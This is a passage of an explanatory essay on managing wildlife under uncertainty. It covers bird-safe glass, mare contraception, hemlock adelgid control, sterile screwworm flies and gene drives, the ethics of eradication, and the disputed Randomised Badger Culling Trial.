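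These calculations quickly become too complicated for people to follow. The solution to the tiger model has 13 parts, while the solution to the finch model, with its four experts, has 18,815. Chadès and colleagues recommend first solving the problem as if managers could see everything. If one action is best in every state, managers gain nothing by modelling the uncertainty.

The Applied Ecologist's *Making optimal adaptive management accessible to everyone* (2022) describes a model of how foxes affect the long-footed potoroo, a threatened Australian marsupial. Researchers kept the number of states small so that experts could supply the inputs and check them against their intuition. The best strategy was much the same whatever the uncertain inputs were, so further research had little value.

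In fisheries, the right response to uncertainty has been less clear. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) describes a conflict between the precautionary principle, which seems to call for more caution the less managers know, and a well-known proof by Reed (1979) that does not lead to that conclusion. The paper traces this conflict to simplifying assumptions that look harmless.

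Managers can go wrong by treating a count as exact. Suppose a stock contains 100 tonnes of fish, the managers want to leave 60 to breed, and their count is equally likely to be 30 tonnes too high or 30 tonnes too low. If they trust the count, they allow a catch of 70 or 10 tonnes, leaving 30 or 90. They leave 60 tonnes on average, but if a stock of less than 40 tonnes collapses, they have an even chance of destroying the fishery. Combining the new count with earlier ones would make such a large error less likely. According to Chadès and colleagues, Memarzadeh and colleagues (2019) found that managing fisheries with a partially observable decision process can prevent overfishing and increase economic returns.

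### Whether the animals are better off

One clear photograph proves that a tiger is alive. No single observation can show whether an intervention has made wild animals' lives better.

Collisions with windows may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America alone. Whether preventing collisions with patterned glass that birds can see improves their welfare depends first on how bad death by collision is. Some birds die quickly from bleeding inside the skull, while others have fractures or internal injuries and take hours to weeks to die. Nobody has good figures for how often each happens. Only two studies have looked at collisions that don't kill the bird at once, one using panes of glass set up in woodland and the other a pilot at a single building.

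The birds that the glass saves will also die later of something else, most often a predator. For species such as the song sparrow, a rough estimate is that a bird saved from a window gains one or two more years. The benefit to that bird is

value of the extra life + suffering avoided at the window − suffering in the later death

Suppose, with invented figures, that 18 months of extra life are worth 3 units and that a collision involves 4 units of suffering. Glass that prevents the collision then benefits the bird by 1 unit if its later death involves 6 units of suffering, but harms it by 1 unit if that death involves 8. Even a careful count of dead birds under windows can't show which figure is right. Researchers would have to study how birds die elsewhere, and they would still disagree about how much a year of a sparrow's life is worth.

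The glass may not increase the number of birds. If food limits the population, each bird that survives a window may leave less food for another, so the glass changes which birds die and how, but not the size of the population. One study found no detectable effect of collisions on bird populations. Other experts dispute this, and the available data have serious biases, partly because people put more effort into counting birds in some places than others.

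If the number of birds does rise, they will eat more insects, compete with other birds for food and space, and leave fewer carcasses at windows for scavengers. The effect on insects may matter even if each insect is given very little weight. If a bird eats 10,000 insects in its extra months of life and each death counts as a ten-thousandth of a unit of harm, the total is 1 unit, enough to cancel the benefit in the first case above. The effect could also be positive if being eaten spares the insects a worse death.

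### Whether this uncertainty is peculiar to wild animals

Many people conclude that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to help wild animals reliably. Some who work on wild animal welfare reply that the same uncertainty affects almost every attempt to do good, and that people notice it here only because they apply a stricter standard. Someone assessing a health programme in Malawi looks at the health of Malawians, and doesn't usually ask whether the programme might put farmers in a neighbouring country out of business, or how it will affect the animals people eat or the wildlife nearby. If it is acceptable to leave out those effects, it should be acceptable to judge bird-safe glass by its effects on birds alone.

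On this argument, other ways of handling indirect effects lead to the same conclusion. One is to count every effect for which there is some evidence and ignore the rest. An advocate of bird-safe glass could then count birds and perhaps insects, but leave out other parts of the ecosystem. Another is to assign a probability to every effect. This is possible for any cause, but when the expected value is close to zero, a small amount of new evidence can reverse the recommendation, and a movement that changed its position on glass every month would achieve little.

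A third approach is to support only interventions that leave the number of animals unchanged, such as stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter. Few health programmes would pass that test, since healthier and richer people use land differently and eat different food. Few policies on artificial intelligence would pass either, since they can affect mining and land use. On this argument, anyone who believes that wild animals matter morally and rejects bird-safe glass because of its unknown side effects should also reject most other charitable work.

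Critics also object that the public may not accept interventions in nature, however well they work. Bird-safe glass seems fairly acceptable to the public, since 22 cities, including New York and Washington, already require it. California has also banned some rodent poisons. But people may have supported these measures to conserve birds or protect pets, so the measures don't show that the public would accept an intervention meant only to reduce the suffering of rats or insects.

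The best reply to the argument is that the direct benefits of health programmes are clearer. A health programme's side effects may be as uncertain as those of bird-safe glass, but its staff can measure whether fewer people die of malaria, and nobody seriously doubts that this is good for those people. They also have generations of experience with similar programmes. It is unclear whether the glass benefits even the birds it saves, so ignoring side effects makes the problem smaller but doesn't solve it. Advocates answer that this is an ordinary research problem, and that the good record of health programmes covers only their effects on humans. Both points seem fair, but until someone does the research, the case for the glass rests mostly on a prior belief that an extra year or two of life is good for a bird. A building's owner could remove the glass if that belief were wrong, but nobody currently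 measures anything that would show the owner it was.

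## Three wildlife choices between a reversible and an irreversible method

Some wildlife interventions have a permanent alternative, though bird-safe glass does not. Managers can vaccinate wild mares against pregnancy or have surgeons sterilise them. To protect hemlock trees from the hemlock woolly adelgid, an insect that kills them, managers can apply pesticide or release beetles that eat the insect. They can suppress the flesh-eating New World screwworm by releasing sterile flies every week, or may some day try to wipe it out with a gene drive. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring and can therefore spread through a population.

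| Method | Cost | How long the effect lasts | What people can undo | What managers see first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for mares | A dose every year | One or two years, possibly for life after repeated doses | Most of it, in the first few years | Fewer foals, once existing pregnancies have ended |
| Surgery on mares | One operation per mare, then operations on new mares | The mare's lifetime | Nothing for the mare, but the herd can recover | Surgical complications |
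| Pesticide on hemlocks | A treatment every few years | Until the insects recover | They can stop treating | Dead insects on treated trees |
| Predatory beetles | A few releases | As long as the beetles have prey | Probably very little once the beetles spread | Fewer insects on the trees where beetles were released |
| Sterile flies | Releases every week | Until the releases stop or fall short | Almost everything, because wild flies return | Released and wild flies in traps |
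| Gene drive | Research, then a few releases | Possibly hundreds of generations | Part of it, with methods still in development | The drive's genes in trapped flies |

### Vaccinating or sterilising wild mares

The two main contraceptive vaccines for wild horses are PZP and GonaCon. PZP contains proteins from the coating of pig eggs. A mare's immune system responds with antibodies that also attach to her own eggs and keep sperm out. GonaCon causes a mare to produce antibodies against a hormone that starts the reproductive cycle, so she often stops coming into heat. It may therefore change how horses behave towards each other as well as how many foals they have.

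According to Bureau of Land Management figures, one treatment with the pellet form of PZP prevents a total of only 0.5 to 1.25 years of foaling. Surgery to remove a mare's ovaries prevents all later foaling, but it can cause bleeding and infection, and some mares may die. Managers can see most of these complications within days or weeks if they keep the mares in a corral, but they may never learn how many died if they release the mares right away.

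Surgery looks much cheaper relative to darting when the comparison covers one mare than when it covers a whole herd. Suppose, with invented figures, that an annual dart costs $200, including the work of finding the mare, and an operation costs $1,000. At a discount rate of 5%, the operation is cheaper for any mare that would otherwise need at least six darts.

But a herd keeps producing new mares. Suppose it has 100 mares, the managers want 60 of them infertile, and a tenth of the mares die and are replaced each year. In present value, darting 60 mares every year costs $252,000, while operating on 60 now and six every year after that costs $180,000. Surgery is 29% cheaper, but both methods have yearly costs.

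If the managers later want more foals, they can stop operating on mares and wait for the effect on the herd to fade. At the same death rate, 35 of the 60 sterile mares will still be alive after five years and 21 after ten.

Vaccination may become less reversible after about four years of annual boosters, which would also reduce the cost advantage of surgery. If five darts made a mare permanently infertile, they would cost about $910 in present value, less than the operation. Managers who dart the same mares every year may therefore be gradually sterilising them without having decided to.

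They could try to avoid this by rotating the mares, treating each one for three years in every five. If every dose worked, 60% of the mares would be infertile in any year and none would receive four boosters in a row. It would take years to find out whether the breaks preserve fertility, and the managers would have to keep records of individual mares.

On Assateague Island, the National Park Service chose the vaccine and kept using it for long enough to see the herd's growth slow.

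### Pesticide or beetles for the hemlock woolly adelgid

The adelgid is a mostly harmless parasite of hemlocks in its native Asia, but hemlocks in the eastern United States seldom survive even a moderate infestation. An eastern hemlock can live for 800 years, so if managers do nothing and an old forest dies, the loss is irreversible on any timescale they could plan for.

Pesticide works quickly, but only on the trees that workers treat. Workers can spray trees less than 30 metres tall if a vehicle can reach them. For other trees, they inject a more expensive chemical into the soil, and the roots carry it up to the leaves. Using beetles takes much less work. Managers only have to find one infested tree and release up to 2,000 beetles on it. If the beetles breed, they look for the remaining adelgids themselves. There is no obvious way to collect the beetles after they are released.

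*Managing exotic pests under uncertainty* (Saphores and Shogren, 2005) models a manager with a single control that removes a fixed share of a pest each time it is used. The best rule in this model is to wait while the pest is scarce and act when it reaches a threshold. The control can be a pesticide or a predator, but the manager must keep applying it either way. The model therefore leaves out the main attraction of a predator, which is that it may keep working by itself.

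Marten and Moore (2010), in *An Options Based Bioeconomic Model for Biological and Chemical Control*, gave the manager both methods and applied the model to western North Carolina. Let *X* be the number of adelgids and *P* the number of beetles, each as a share of its maximum. Apart from random shocks, the populations change each year by

Adelgids: 0.3 × *X* × (1 − *X*) − 2 × *P* × *X*

Beetles: 0.3 × *P* × (1 − *P*/*X*)

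The first term for the adelgids is their natural growth, which slows as they run out of room. The second is the number the beetles eat. The beetles grow the same way, except that their limit depends on how many adelgids there are.

Damage to the forest is $10 million × *X*² a year, an estimate that relies on a 2006 survey of what people would pay to protect hemlocks. Left alone, the adelgids approach their maximum and do about $10 million of damage a year. With beetles and no random shocks, both populations are in equilibrium at 13%, and the damage falls to about $170,000 a year.

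The costs also favour beetles. Under the model's cost formula, halving the number of adelgids with pesticide costs about $2.2 million however many there are, because they take more work to find as they become scarcer. Bringing the beetles from zero to 5% of their maximum costs about $210,000. If pesticide cuts adelgids from 40% to 20% and there are no beetles, the adelgids return to 40% in a little over three years.

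Marten and Moore ran 10,000 simulations of 50 years each, starting with the adelgids at 5% of their maximum. When the manager responded at once, none of the runs needed pesticide. In a typical run, the manager released beetles in years 3, 4 and 28. When only pesticide was available, a typical run needed 12 pesticide treatments. Having beetles as well as pesticide cut the total cost by about half.

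A different plan may be best if the response is delayed because nobody notices the adelgids or because money and planning take too long. Where adelgids are abundant and beetles scarce, the manager should use both methods, even though the pesticide destroys some of the beetles' food. The pesticide reduces heavy damage immediately, and it costs less per insect when insects are easy to find. But the delay has to be substantial to justify using both. In the run that Marten and Moore describe for a late response, the adelgids reached half their maximum in year 11, and the manager still released only beetles both times.

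So poor detection strengthens the case for the reversible method here, at least as an addition. In the earlier model with a detection rate, slow detection of harm from the intervention was a reason to commit or do nothing. With the adelgid, the original problem goes unnoticed, and by the time managers see it they need something that works fast. Saphores and Shogren similarly warn that a long gap between finding a pest and being able to control it can be very costly, so faster research is worth paying for.

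The result depends heavily on how many adelgids the beetles eat. Marten and Moore based that figure on experiments at six sites, where releasing 2,400–3,600 beetles reduced adelgids on the release trees by 47–88% in five months. If the beetles were half as effective as assumed across a whole forest, the yearly damage once both populations were in balance would be about $530,000, or roughly three times as much as at the assumed effectiveness. If they were a quarter as effective, the manager should not release them.

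Results from five months on a release tree may not predict what beetles will do in a forest over 50 years. When Marten and Moore wrote, it was too soon to tell whether beetles could reverse the damage in the field, though managers agreed that they were the most promising long-term method. Beetles are also harder to test fairly than pesticide. Researchers can apply pesticide to one tree and leave its neighbour untreated for comparison, but beetles that establish themselves will spread to the untreated trees, and the more successful they are, the sooner researchers lose those trees as a comparison.

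The model leaves out the main reason to worry about an irreversible release, which is that the beetles could become pests themselves. Marten and Moore assume that the beetles cannot live on any native species, and they note in a footnote that adding this risk would be difficult and may deserve further research. An example with invented figures shows how the risk could change the decision. Suppose that the beetles would save $10 million in present value, but would do $2 million of damage a year forever if they turned to other prey. At the model's discount rate of 5%, that damage has a present value of $40 million, so releasing the beetles would be worthwhile only if the chance of it were below 25%.

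If the damage began after 20 years, discounting would reduce it to about $15 million, and the managers could accept a risk of up to 66%. They would see good results for 20 years before anything went wrong. Laboratory tests of what else the beetles will eat are therefore more useful than further counts of how many adelgids they remove.

### How sterile flies work

A female screwworm lays her eggs at the edge of a wound or on a body opening, such as the navel of a newborn calf. The larvae burrow into the flesh and enlarge the wound, which can kill the animal if untreated. The life cycle takes about three weeks, according to *Genomic analyses of a livestock pest, the New World screwworm*.

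The usual way to control the fly is to release sterile flies from planes. A factory breeds the flies in huge numbers and exposes the pupae to radiation, which makes the adults sterile. A female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, her eggs never hatch. If *W* wild males compete on equal terms with *S* sterile ones, the share of wild females that produce young is *W* ÷ (*W* + *S*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an area has one million wild males and the same number of wild females, and that the population would otherwise grow fivefold in each generation. The number of wild males then depends on how many sterile males managers release in every generation:

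| Generation | 9 million sterile males | 3 million sterile males | No releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1.84 million | 25 million |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3.49 million | 125 million |
| 4 | 50 | 9.39 million | 625 million |

At the start, managers need more than four million sterile males to shrink the population. Each generation is easier to suppress than the last if they release enough, but the wild population grows despite the releases if they release too few. By the fourth generation in the middle column, the wild population is more than 98% smaller than it would have been without releases, but it has still grown ninefold, so someone who only counted flies would conclude that the programme was useless.

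Most programmes release both sexes, which wastes effort because sterile males then mate with sterile females. The US Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health agency describes a new strain, NovoFly, that produces only males (USDA APHIS, 2026). According to NC State University, where researchers developed such strains, the factory flies carry a gene that kills females unless their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline. Staff add tetracycline while they build up the colony and leave it out for the last generation.

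This effectively doubles the supply of sterile males. In the example, going from three million to six million would turn growth into decline. Males also need less radiation than females, which leaves them healthier and more likely to mate. NovoFly carries a red fluorescent protein, so people checking traps can tell released flies from wild ones. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed emergency use of NovoFly in June 2026, and the agriculture department still irradiates every fly.

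### The return of the screwworm

Sterile flies eradicated the screwworm from the United States in 1966. The campaign then moved south, and by 2006 North and Central America were officially free of it. After that, sterile flies from a factory in Panama, released along the Colombian border, kept the screwworm from returning.

The barrier failed in early 2023, when officials found about 800 cases in Panama's Darién province. *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the joint US–Panamanian commission in charge decided in April 2023 to increase production from 20 million to 100 million flies a week, but took 19 months to do so. Mexico confirmed its first cases in the month production reached that level, and had about 51,000 by November 2026.

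The first US case of the outbreak followed on 3 June 2026. By 29 November there had been 191 animal infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Of these, 51 were from June to September, 36 from October and 104 from November.

Mexico and Panama produce about 150 million sterile flies a week. The 1960s campaign needed 500 million, and experts recommend the same number now. If all of these flies were male, there would be as many males as in 300 million flies of both sexes, which is still too few. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) also reports that the shortage is hampering the response.

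The United States has no factory of its own. In March 2026 the government awarded a $610 million contract to build one in Texas, and another $250 million is meant to let it open sooner, on 1 April 2027, according to Infobae's *Cómo Estados Unidos quedó expuesto al gusano barrenador carnívoro* (2026). The agriculture department estimates that an established screwworm population would cost Texas livestock owners $1.8–2 billion a year. Preventing half of one year's losses would therefore cover the cost of building the factory, but not the cost of running it.

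Several things seem to have weakened the barrier. Maximillian Seunik directs Screwworm Free Future, which wants to eradicate the fly from the Americas. In the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *A Conversation with Maximillian Seunik, Screwworm Free Future*, he blames disruption at the Panama factory during the COVID-19 pandemic, more movement of people and animals through the Darién jungle, and new pastures near the barrier. Other factories had closed over the years, so the whole region depended on the Panama factory. Experts cited by Gibson (2026) in *Mosquitoes, Screwworms, and Revisiting the Problem of Control* suspect that the factory's males had also become less attractive to wild females.

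The screwworm programme is therefore a real example of a reversible programme that ended without anyone deciding to end it. The barrier lasted 15–17 years after 2006, depending on whether the outbreak began around 2021, as Seunik thinks, or in 2023. One failure over that period suggests a rate of around 6% a year, though a single case is weak evidence. In the earlier model, a failure rate of about 8% made the irreversible option as good as the reversible one. Recovery is also expensive because it takes about 25 times as many flies a week as the factory was making when the barrier broke.

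Managers can't easily tell how well the current releases are working. Cases nearly tripled from October to November, but they might have risen much faster without the releases. If cases fall in a cold winter, the weather may be the cause. Almost all the recorded infestations are in livestock and pets, whose owners look for wounds, and only two are in wild animals, both elk. Nobody knows how many deer are infested, so anyone concerned mainly with wild animals has very little evidence for judging the releases.

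### How a gene drive would spread

A gene drive could replace the weekly releases with a few initial ones. Researchers in Uruguay want to use one that sterilises females. In general, such a drive works as follows:

1. Scientists insert the drive into a gene that females need in order to be fertile. It contains Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to that gene.
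2. A modified male mates with a wild female, and their young inherit one chromosome with the drive and one without.
3. In the cells that will become their eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the normal chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the other chromosome, and so copies the drive as well.
4. Almost all of the next generation's eggs and sperm then carry the drive, instead of half.
5. A female with one copy can still breed. Once the drive is common, most females inherit two copies and are sterile, and the population collapses.

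*Assessing target genes for homing suppression gene drive* calls the copying in the third step homing. A simple calculation shows how quickly it could work. Suppose the drive starts in 1% of the gene copies in a population, homing succeeds 95% of the time, females with two copies are sterile, and the flies mate at random:

| Generation | Share of gene copies with the drive | Share of females that are sterile |
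|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 38% | 15% |
| 9 | 76% | 58% |
| 11 | 96% | 92% |

An ordinary gene with no effect on breeding would stay at about 1%. The flies have a three-week life cycle, so the eleventh generation would come about seven months after the first. The drive would spread more slowly in real landscapes, where flies live in scattered groups.

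How soon managers notice a change depends on what they measure. If the wild population could otherwise grow fivefold in each generation, as in the earlier example, it would not shrink until more than 80% of females were sterile, around the eleventh generation. Counts of flies or infested cattle would barely change for the first six months. Genetic tests would detect the drive much sooner. In the third generation, about 7% of flies would carry it, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one carrier.

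The gene drive might not work so well in practice, because cells sometimes repair the cut by joining the broken ends, which can change the sequence so that the guide no longer recognises it. *A small-molecule approach to restore female sterility phenotype* explains that such resistance can block the drive while leaving the gene working. Females with a resistant gene would stay fertile while others became sterile, so resistance could spread quickly. The intervention would then have released an engineered gene into the wild with little lasting benefit.

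Researchers have used gene drives to eliminate mosquito populations in the laboratory, but by early 2024 nobody had tested one in the field, according to *Gene drive and genetic sex conversion in the global agricultural pest*. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Scientists in Uruguay investigate deployment of gene drives to eradicate screwworms* (2024) reports that the Uruguayan team was about to start caged trials with a $450,000 grant from the Inter-American Development Bank. In June 2026, Colossal Biosciences, a genetic engineering company, proposed using a drive to eliminate the screwworm in the United States. The proposal promotes the company's own technology and is still far from a tested drive.

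### Drives that fade and drives that reverse

Some genetic methods have only temporary effects. The simplest is to release the male-only strain without irradiating it. Each male passes the female-killing gene to all his young, so his daughters die but his sons survive. If each son has one copy, half of his young inherit it, and the share keeps halving in later generations. If managers changed their minds and stopped the releases, the gene would soon become rare.

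A daisy drive lasts longer but should also fade. It divides the machinery into a chain in which each element drives the next. Nothing drives the first element, so natural selection gradually removes it, then the second, and so on down the chain. Elements that have already reached every member of the population will stay, though, so managers have to judge the chain's length well.

Other drives spread only above a threshold frequency. Marshall and Hay (2014), in *Medusa*, proposed using one to cause a local, reversible population crash. Managers could eliminate the drive by releasing enough wild insects to push its frequency below the threshold. For example, if the threshold were 50% and 60,000 of 100,000 insects carried the drive, they would need to add more than 20,000 wild ones. With screwworms, this would mean releasing fertile flies whose larvae eat live animals, and ranchers seem very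 unlikely to agree to that.

For a drive that has already spread, the usual proposal is to release a second drive that targets the first and reverses the genetic change. Eckerström Liedholm explains that the second drive's cutting machinery would remain in the population, though he thinks it would probably have little effect on the animals or the ecosystem. A more complex method, which combines daisy drives with a design that puts insects with one copy at a disadvantage, might remove that machinery too. People could also let a small number of unmodified survivors rebuild the population, but it would have lost much of its genetic diversity and would need a long time to regain it.

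All of this seems more promising for a drive that changes a trait than for one that destroys a population. Suppose managers notice the drive in the table in the seventh generation, when 15% of females are sterile, and release a reversal drive at a frequency of 1% in the eighth. If it spread at the same rate as the first, it would reach only 13% of gene copies by the twelfth generation, when about 96% of females would be sterile. Managers would need to have a much larger release ready in advance. A population that falls below a certain size may also die out even if the drive has no further effect.

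Eckerström Liedholm sees gene drives as a possible exception to the conflict between persistence and reversibility. A drive could keep even a harmful gene in a population for a few hundred generations, or roughly 10 to 20 years for screwworms, and people might be able to reverse it deliberately. But he wrote in 2019 that any immediate use in the wild would probably be highly negligent. After thorough laboratory tests, he would start with isolated populations of species that are not under threat.

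Extinction is the irreversible outcome that worries people most, and he notes that nobody can currently bring back an extinct species. Keeping a captive colony would partly avoid this problem. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines full extinction as eradication everywhere outside such colonies, so a species could be extinct by this definition while people kept the means to restore it. Factories already breed screwworms by the million. The captive flies would have less genetic diversity than the wild population and might adapt to factory life, so a planner who wants to be able to restore the species should preserve flies from many regions before any release.

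Even if the extinction is permanent, its effects on welfare might fade. When a species disappears, others often take over its role, so another parasite might eventually infest the same wounds. Eckerström Liedholm suggests that if nothing took its place, the effects could last a few million years, as long as an average species survives.

### The case for and against deliberate extinction

Kaebnick and colleagues' paper began when James Collins suggested, over lunch at a meeting on gene drives, that genome editing should perhaps never cause full extinction. The group's answer was "almost, but not quite", according to ASU News' *Gene editing, extinction and ethics* (2025).

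Most of the group found the case for eradicating the screwworm compelling. The larvae cause great suffering, infections are hard to treat, and human patients describe a slow and painful disease. Livestock losses also reduce food security. The group argues that people have a greater responsibility for domestic animals than for wild ones. The Hastings Center, the bioethics institute that helped organise the work, adds that economic interest alone would not have been enough and the suffering of domestic animals moved the group most.

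Against this, they consider two kinds of value. The species may have intrinsic value, meaning value apart from anything it does for others, though they note that philosophers dispute whether a species has such value merely because it is a species. The fly may also benefit the environment, for example by feeding predators or limiting the number of deer. But some research suggests that it isn't ecologically vital, and they know of no substantial environmental effects of its eradication from North and Central America.

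How strongly those decades without visible harm support eradication depends on how likely ecologists were to notice harm. Suppose eradication initially had a 70% probability of being beneficial. If ecologists had a 2% chance each year of recognising any harm, 60 years without finding it would raise that probability to 89%. With a 0.2% chance each year, it would rise to only 72%. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledge that the fly's environmental role is not well studied, so the lower detection rate may be closer. Screwworm Free Future lists the ecological effects of removing the fly from South America among its research priorities, which suggests that even advocates consider the question open.

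Even so, sterile releases have been an unusually good pilot for a gene drive. They removed the fly from half a continent, producing the same absence of screwworms that a drive would, while people could still let the fly return. Treating hemlocks with pesticide, by comparison, doesn't show what a new beetle will eat. Sterile releases can't show whether a drive would stay within one species or keep working, or how South American ecosystems would respond.

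Kaebnick and colleagues also question whether genome editing differs morally from sterilising flies with radiation, which damages the flies' genes and so also changes genomes to reduce a population. They ask why, if an edit is acceptable in flies that people then sterilise, the same edit would be unacceptable with a gene drive. This is a good reply to people who object to altering genomes as such, but a weaker one to people who worry about mistakes, because managers can stop releasing sterile flies, whereas a drive spreads by itself.

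Gibson, a bioethicist, accepts most of the case for eradication but still hesitates. He draws on the philosopher Michael Sandel's criticism of a "drive to mastery", the wish to remake the world to suit human preferences. He also thinks people are poor at predicting ecological results, and gives the example of the cane toads brought to Australia in 1935, though he admits that such failures came from introducing species, not removing them. His main fear is that eradicating a flesh-eating parasite, even if it makes the world better, could set a precedent that makes people comfortable deciding which species deserve to exist.

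Kaebnick answers the worry about precedent by pointing to courts, which can decide a hard case narrowly so that it doesn't set a broad rule. The group takes this approach to other species. The argument for eradicating the mosquitoes that carry malaria may be even stronger than the one for the screwworm, because malaria kills more than half a million people a year, but vaccines, bed nets and other measures could eliminate the parasite without wiping out the mosquitoes. The group also opposes using gene drives against invasive rats and mice on islands if there is more than a negligible risk of global extinction.

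By the same reasoning, the case for a screwworm gene drive depends on whether milder methods would work. The fly lives in every South American country except Chile, and a 2005 estimate put the continent's losses at $3.6 billion a year. Releasing sterile flies worked in North and Central America but is probably too expensive for most of South America. The realistic alternative to a gene drive there may be to do nothing, unless male-only strains lower the cost enough. A plan from the International Atomic Energy Agency still relies entirely on standard sterile releases. Kaebnick and colleagues say that improved sterile releases and unsterilised male-only flies would greatly increase the chance of success, and researchers have already developed both. Trying those first would cost less than the present method and leave the decision about a gene drive open.

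A drive would also take the choice away from other countries. Uruguay can run and stop sterile releases on its own territory, but a drive that spread without limit could cross into Brazil and Argentina whether or not they had agreed. Kaebnick and colleagues think local people, especially Indigenous peoples, should usually have the most say over releases on their land. They find it harder to say who should decide on full extinction, because people far from a species also claim a stake in whether it survives.

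## Policies that are reversible on paper and disputed in their effects

A government can call off a badger cull at any time, which makes the policy much easier to reverse on paper than a gene drive. England culled badgers for more than a decade to protect cattle from bovine tuberculosis, a bacterial disease that costs the country over £150 million a year, according to *Bovine tuberculosis model validation against a field study of badger vaccination*. Defra, the environment and farming ministry, put the toll over about ten years at more than 278,000 cattle and 230,000 badgers in *Government announces TB Eradication Strategy refresh to end the badger cull* (2024). The government had a large randomised trial to guide it, but researchers still disagree about whether that trial showed any benefit.

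### What the trial found

Badgers and cattle can infect each other with bovine TB. *Bovine TB strategy review update* (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier badger culling policy ran from 1975 to 1997, when a review chaired by John Krebs recommended an experiment to test whether culling worked.

The Randomised Badger Culling Trial covered 30 areas of about 100 km² each, all with a lot of tuberculosis in cattle. Its designers grouped the areas into ten sets of three and randomly assigned each area a treatment (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024, *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling*). In one area of each set, teams killed as many badgers as they could and returned about once a year (proactive culling). In another, they culled only near herds that had become infected (reactive culling). In the third, they only surveyed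 the badgers. Culling began in 1998 and ended in 2005. The designers planned to collect 50 "triplet-years" of data, equivalent to following all ten sets for five years.

The main outcome was the number of confirmed herd breakdowns, meaning tuberculosis incidents in a herd where a post-mortem found typical lesions or a laboratory grew the bacterium. Reactive culling in the trial stopped in 2003 after an interim analysis found that it had increased confirmed breakdowns. Later studies suggested that breakdowns increased because the surviving badgers ranged further and mixed more, so each infected badger could come into contact with more herds.

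Proactive culling reduced confirmed breakdowns inside the culled areas by 18.7% up to September 2005 (95% confidence interval 6.2–29.4%). The same method of analysis showed a 28.8% increase on unculled land within 2 km. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues again found a high probability of harm in these neighbouring areas.

The net effect therefore depends on the size of the culled area. Suppose the area is a circle and breakdowns would otherwise be spread evenly. A circle of 100 km² has about 83 km² of land within 2 km outside its edge, so the extra breakdowns outside would outnumber those prevented inside. A circle of 300 km² has only about 135 km² of such land, so culling would prevent more breakdowns than it caused. The two effects balance at around 155 km². These figures cover only the trial years, and the benefit inside grew with each annual cull. The scientists who ran the trial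 concluded that culling had a small positive effect overall.

The benefit also seemed to outlast the culling. In one analysis, it was no longer detectable by 2010, but a longer analysis, up to March 2013, found 25.9% fewer confirmed breakdowns after the trial in the culled areas than in the survey-only areas.

### Why the trial did not end the dispute

The trial took years and covered 3,000 km², but the comparison of proactive culling with no culling has only 20 data points, one for each area. The areas averaged 44 confirmed breakdowns each. A reduction of 18.7% would mean roughly 49 in an unculled area and 40 in a culled one, a difference of 9. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 9. Averaging over ten pairs cuts this error to about 3, so a real difference of 9 should be detectable. But if unmeasured differences between areas double the variance,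 the error rises to about 4.2, and the result is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, reanalysed the data and found no effect. Mills and colleagues, one of whom was the first author of the original analysis, tested the alternatives and defended the original result. Their estimates for the culled areas include these:

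| Method of analysis | Change in confirmed breakdowns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis of counts | −18.7% | −29.4% to −6.2% |
| Counts, with a different allowance for variation | −18.7% | −24.6% to −12.3% |
| Breakdowns per herd per year | −13.7% | −25.2% to −0.4% |
| Breakdowns per herd per year, with a looser allowance for variation | −13.6% | −31.3% to +8.6% |
| Bayesian analysis that ignores which areas were in the same set | −13.8% | −31.5% to +7.2% |

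One disagreement is about how to allow for the number of herds. The original analysis estimated the relationship between herds and breakdowns from the data, and its estimate implies that doubling the number of herds would increase breakdowns by only about 3.5%. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) call this biologically implausible in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, a reply to Mills and colleagues, and prefer to analyse breakdowns per herd. Mills and colleagues object that this requires breakdowns to double whenever the number of herds doubles, which is also a strong assumption. Analysing breakdowns per herd reduces the estimated benefit from about 19% to 14%.

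Torgerson and colleagues also argue that the original analysis is too complicated for the data, because it estimates 13 quantities from 20 data points. They compare analyses using AICc, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each extra quantity, so lower is better. The original analysis scores 203.0, while one with no culling effect and no separate term for each set of areas scores 154.2. The gap comes from a correction for small samples, which adds about 61 points to the original and only 3 to the simpler analysis. Without the correction, the original would have the better score, 142 compared with 152.

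This kind of correction is reasonable with so few data points. But the simpler analysis leaves out both the culling effect and the grouping of areas, so its better score doesn't show that culling had no effect. The analysis in the last row of the table is more informative about culling because it drops only the grouping. It gives a 92% probability that culling reduced confirmed breakdowns. Torgerson and colleagues report errors in five of the eight Bayesian analyses by Mills and colleagues, but not in this one.

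The result depends most on which breakdowns are counted. According to Torgerson and colleagues, including unconfirmed breakdowns removes the evidence of any effect. They argue that these herds were infected, because the skin test gives no false positives and routine meat inspection detects only 46% of infections. Their argument requires an almost perfect test, because if it wrongly flagged just one healthy animal in 1,000, a disease-free herd of 200 would have an 18% chance of at least one false positive. Culling badgers could not prevent false positives, so counting them would make a real effect harder to see. But if the unconfirmed breakdowns were real infections, an effective cull should have reduced them too.

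Godfray and colleagues concluded that the trial provides some evidence that culling reduced confirmed breakdowns, but weaker evidence than the first analyses suggested. That seems right. Most estimates of the reduction are between 13% and 19%, and the dispute is largely over how confidently to rule out zero effect. *Robust inference and errors in studies of wildlife control* describes a similar difficulty in a randomised trial of poisoning foxes to protect Australian sheep, which found highly variable effects.

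### What the later culls added

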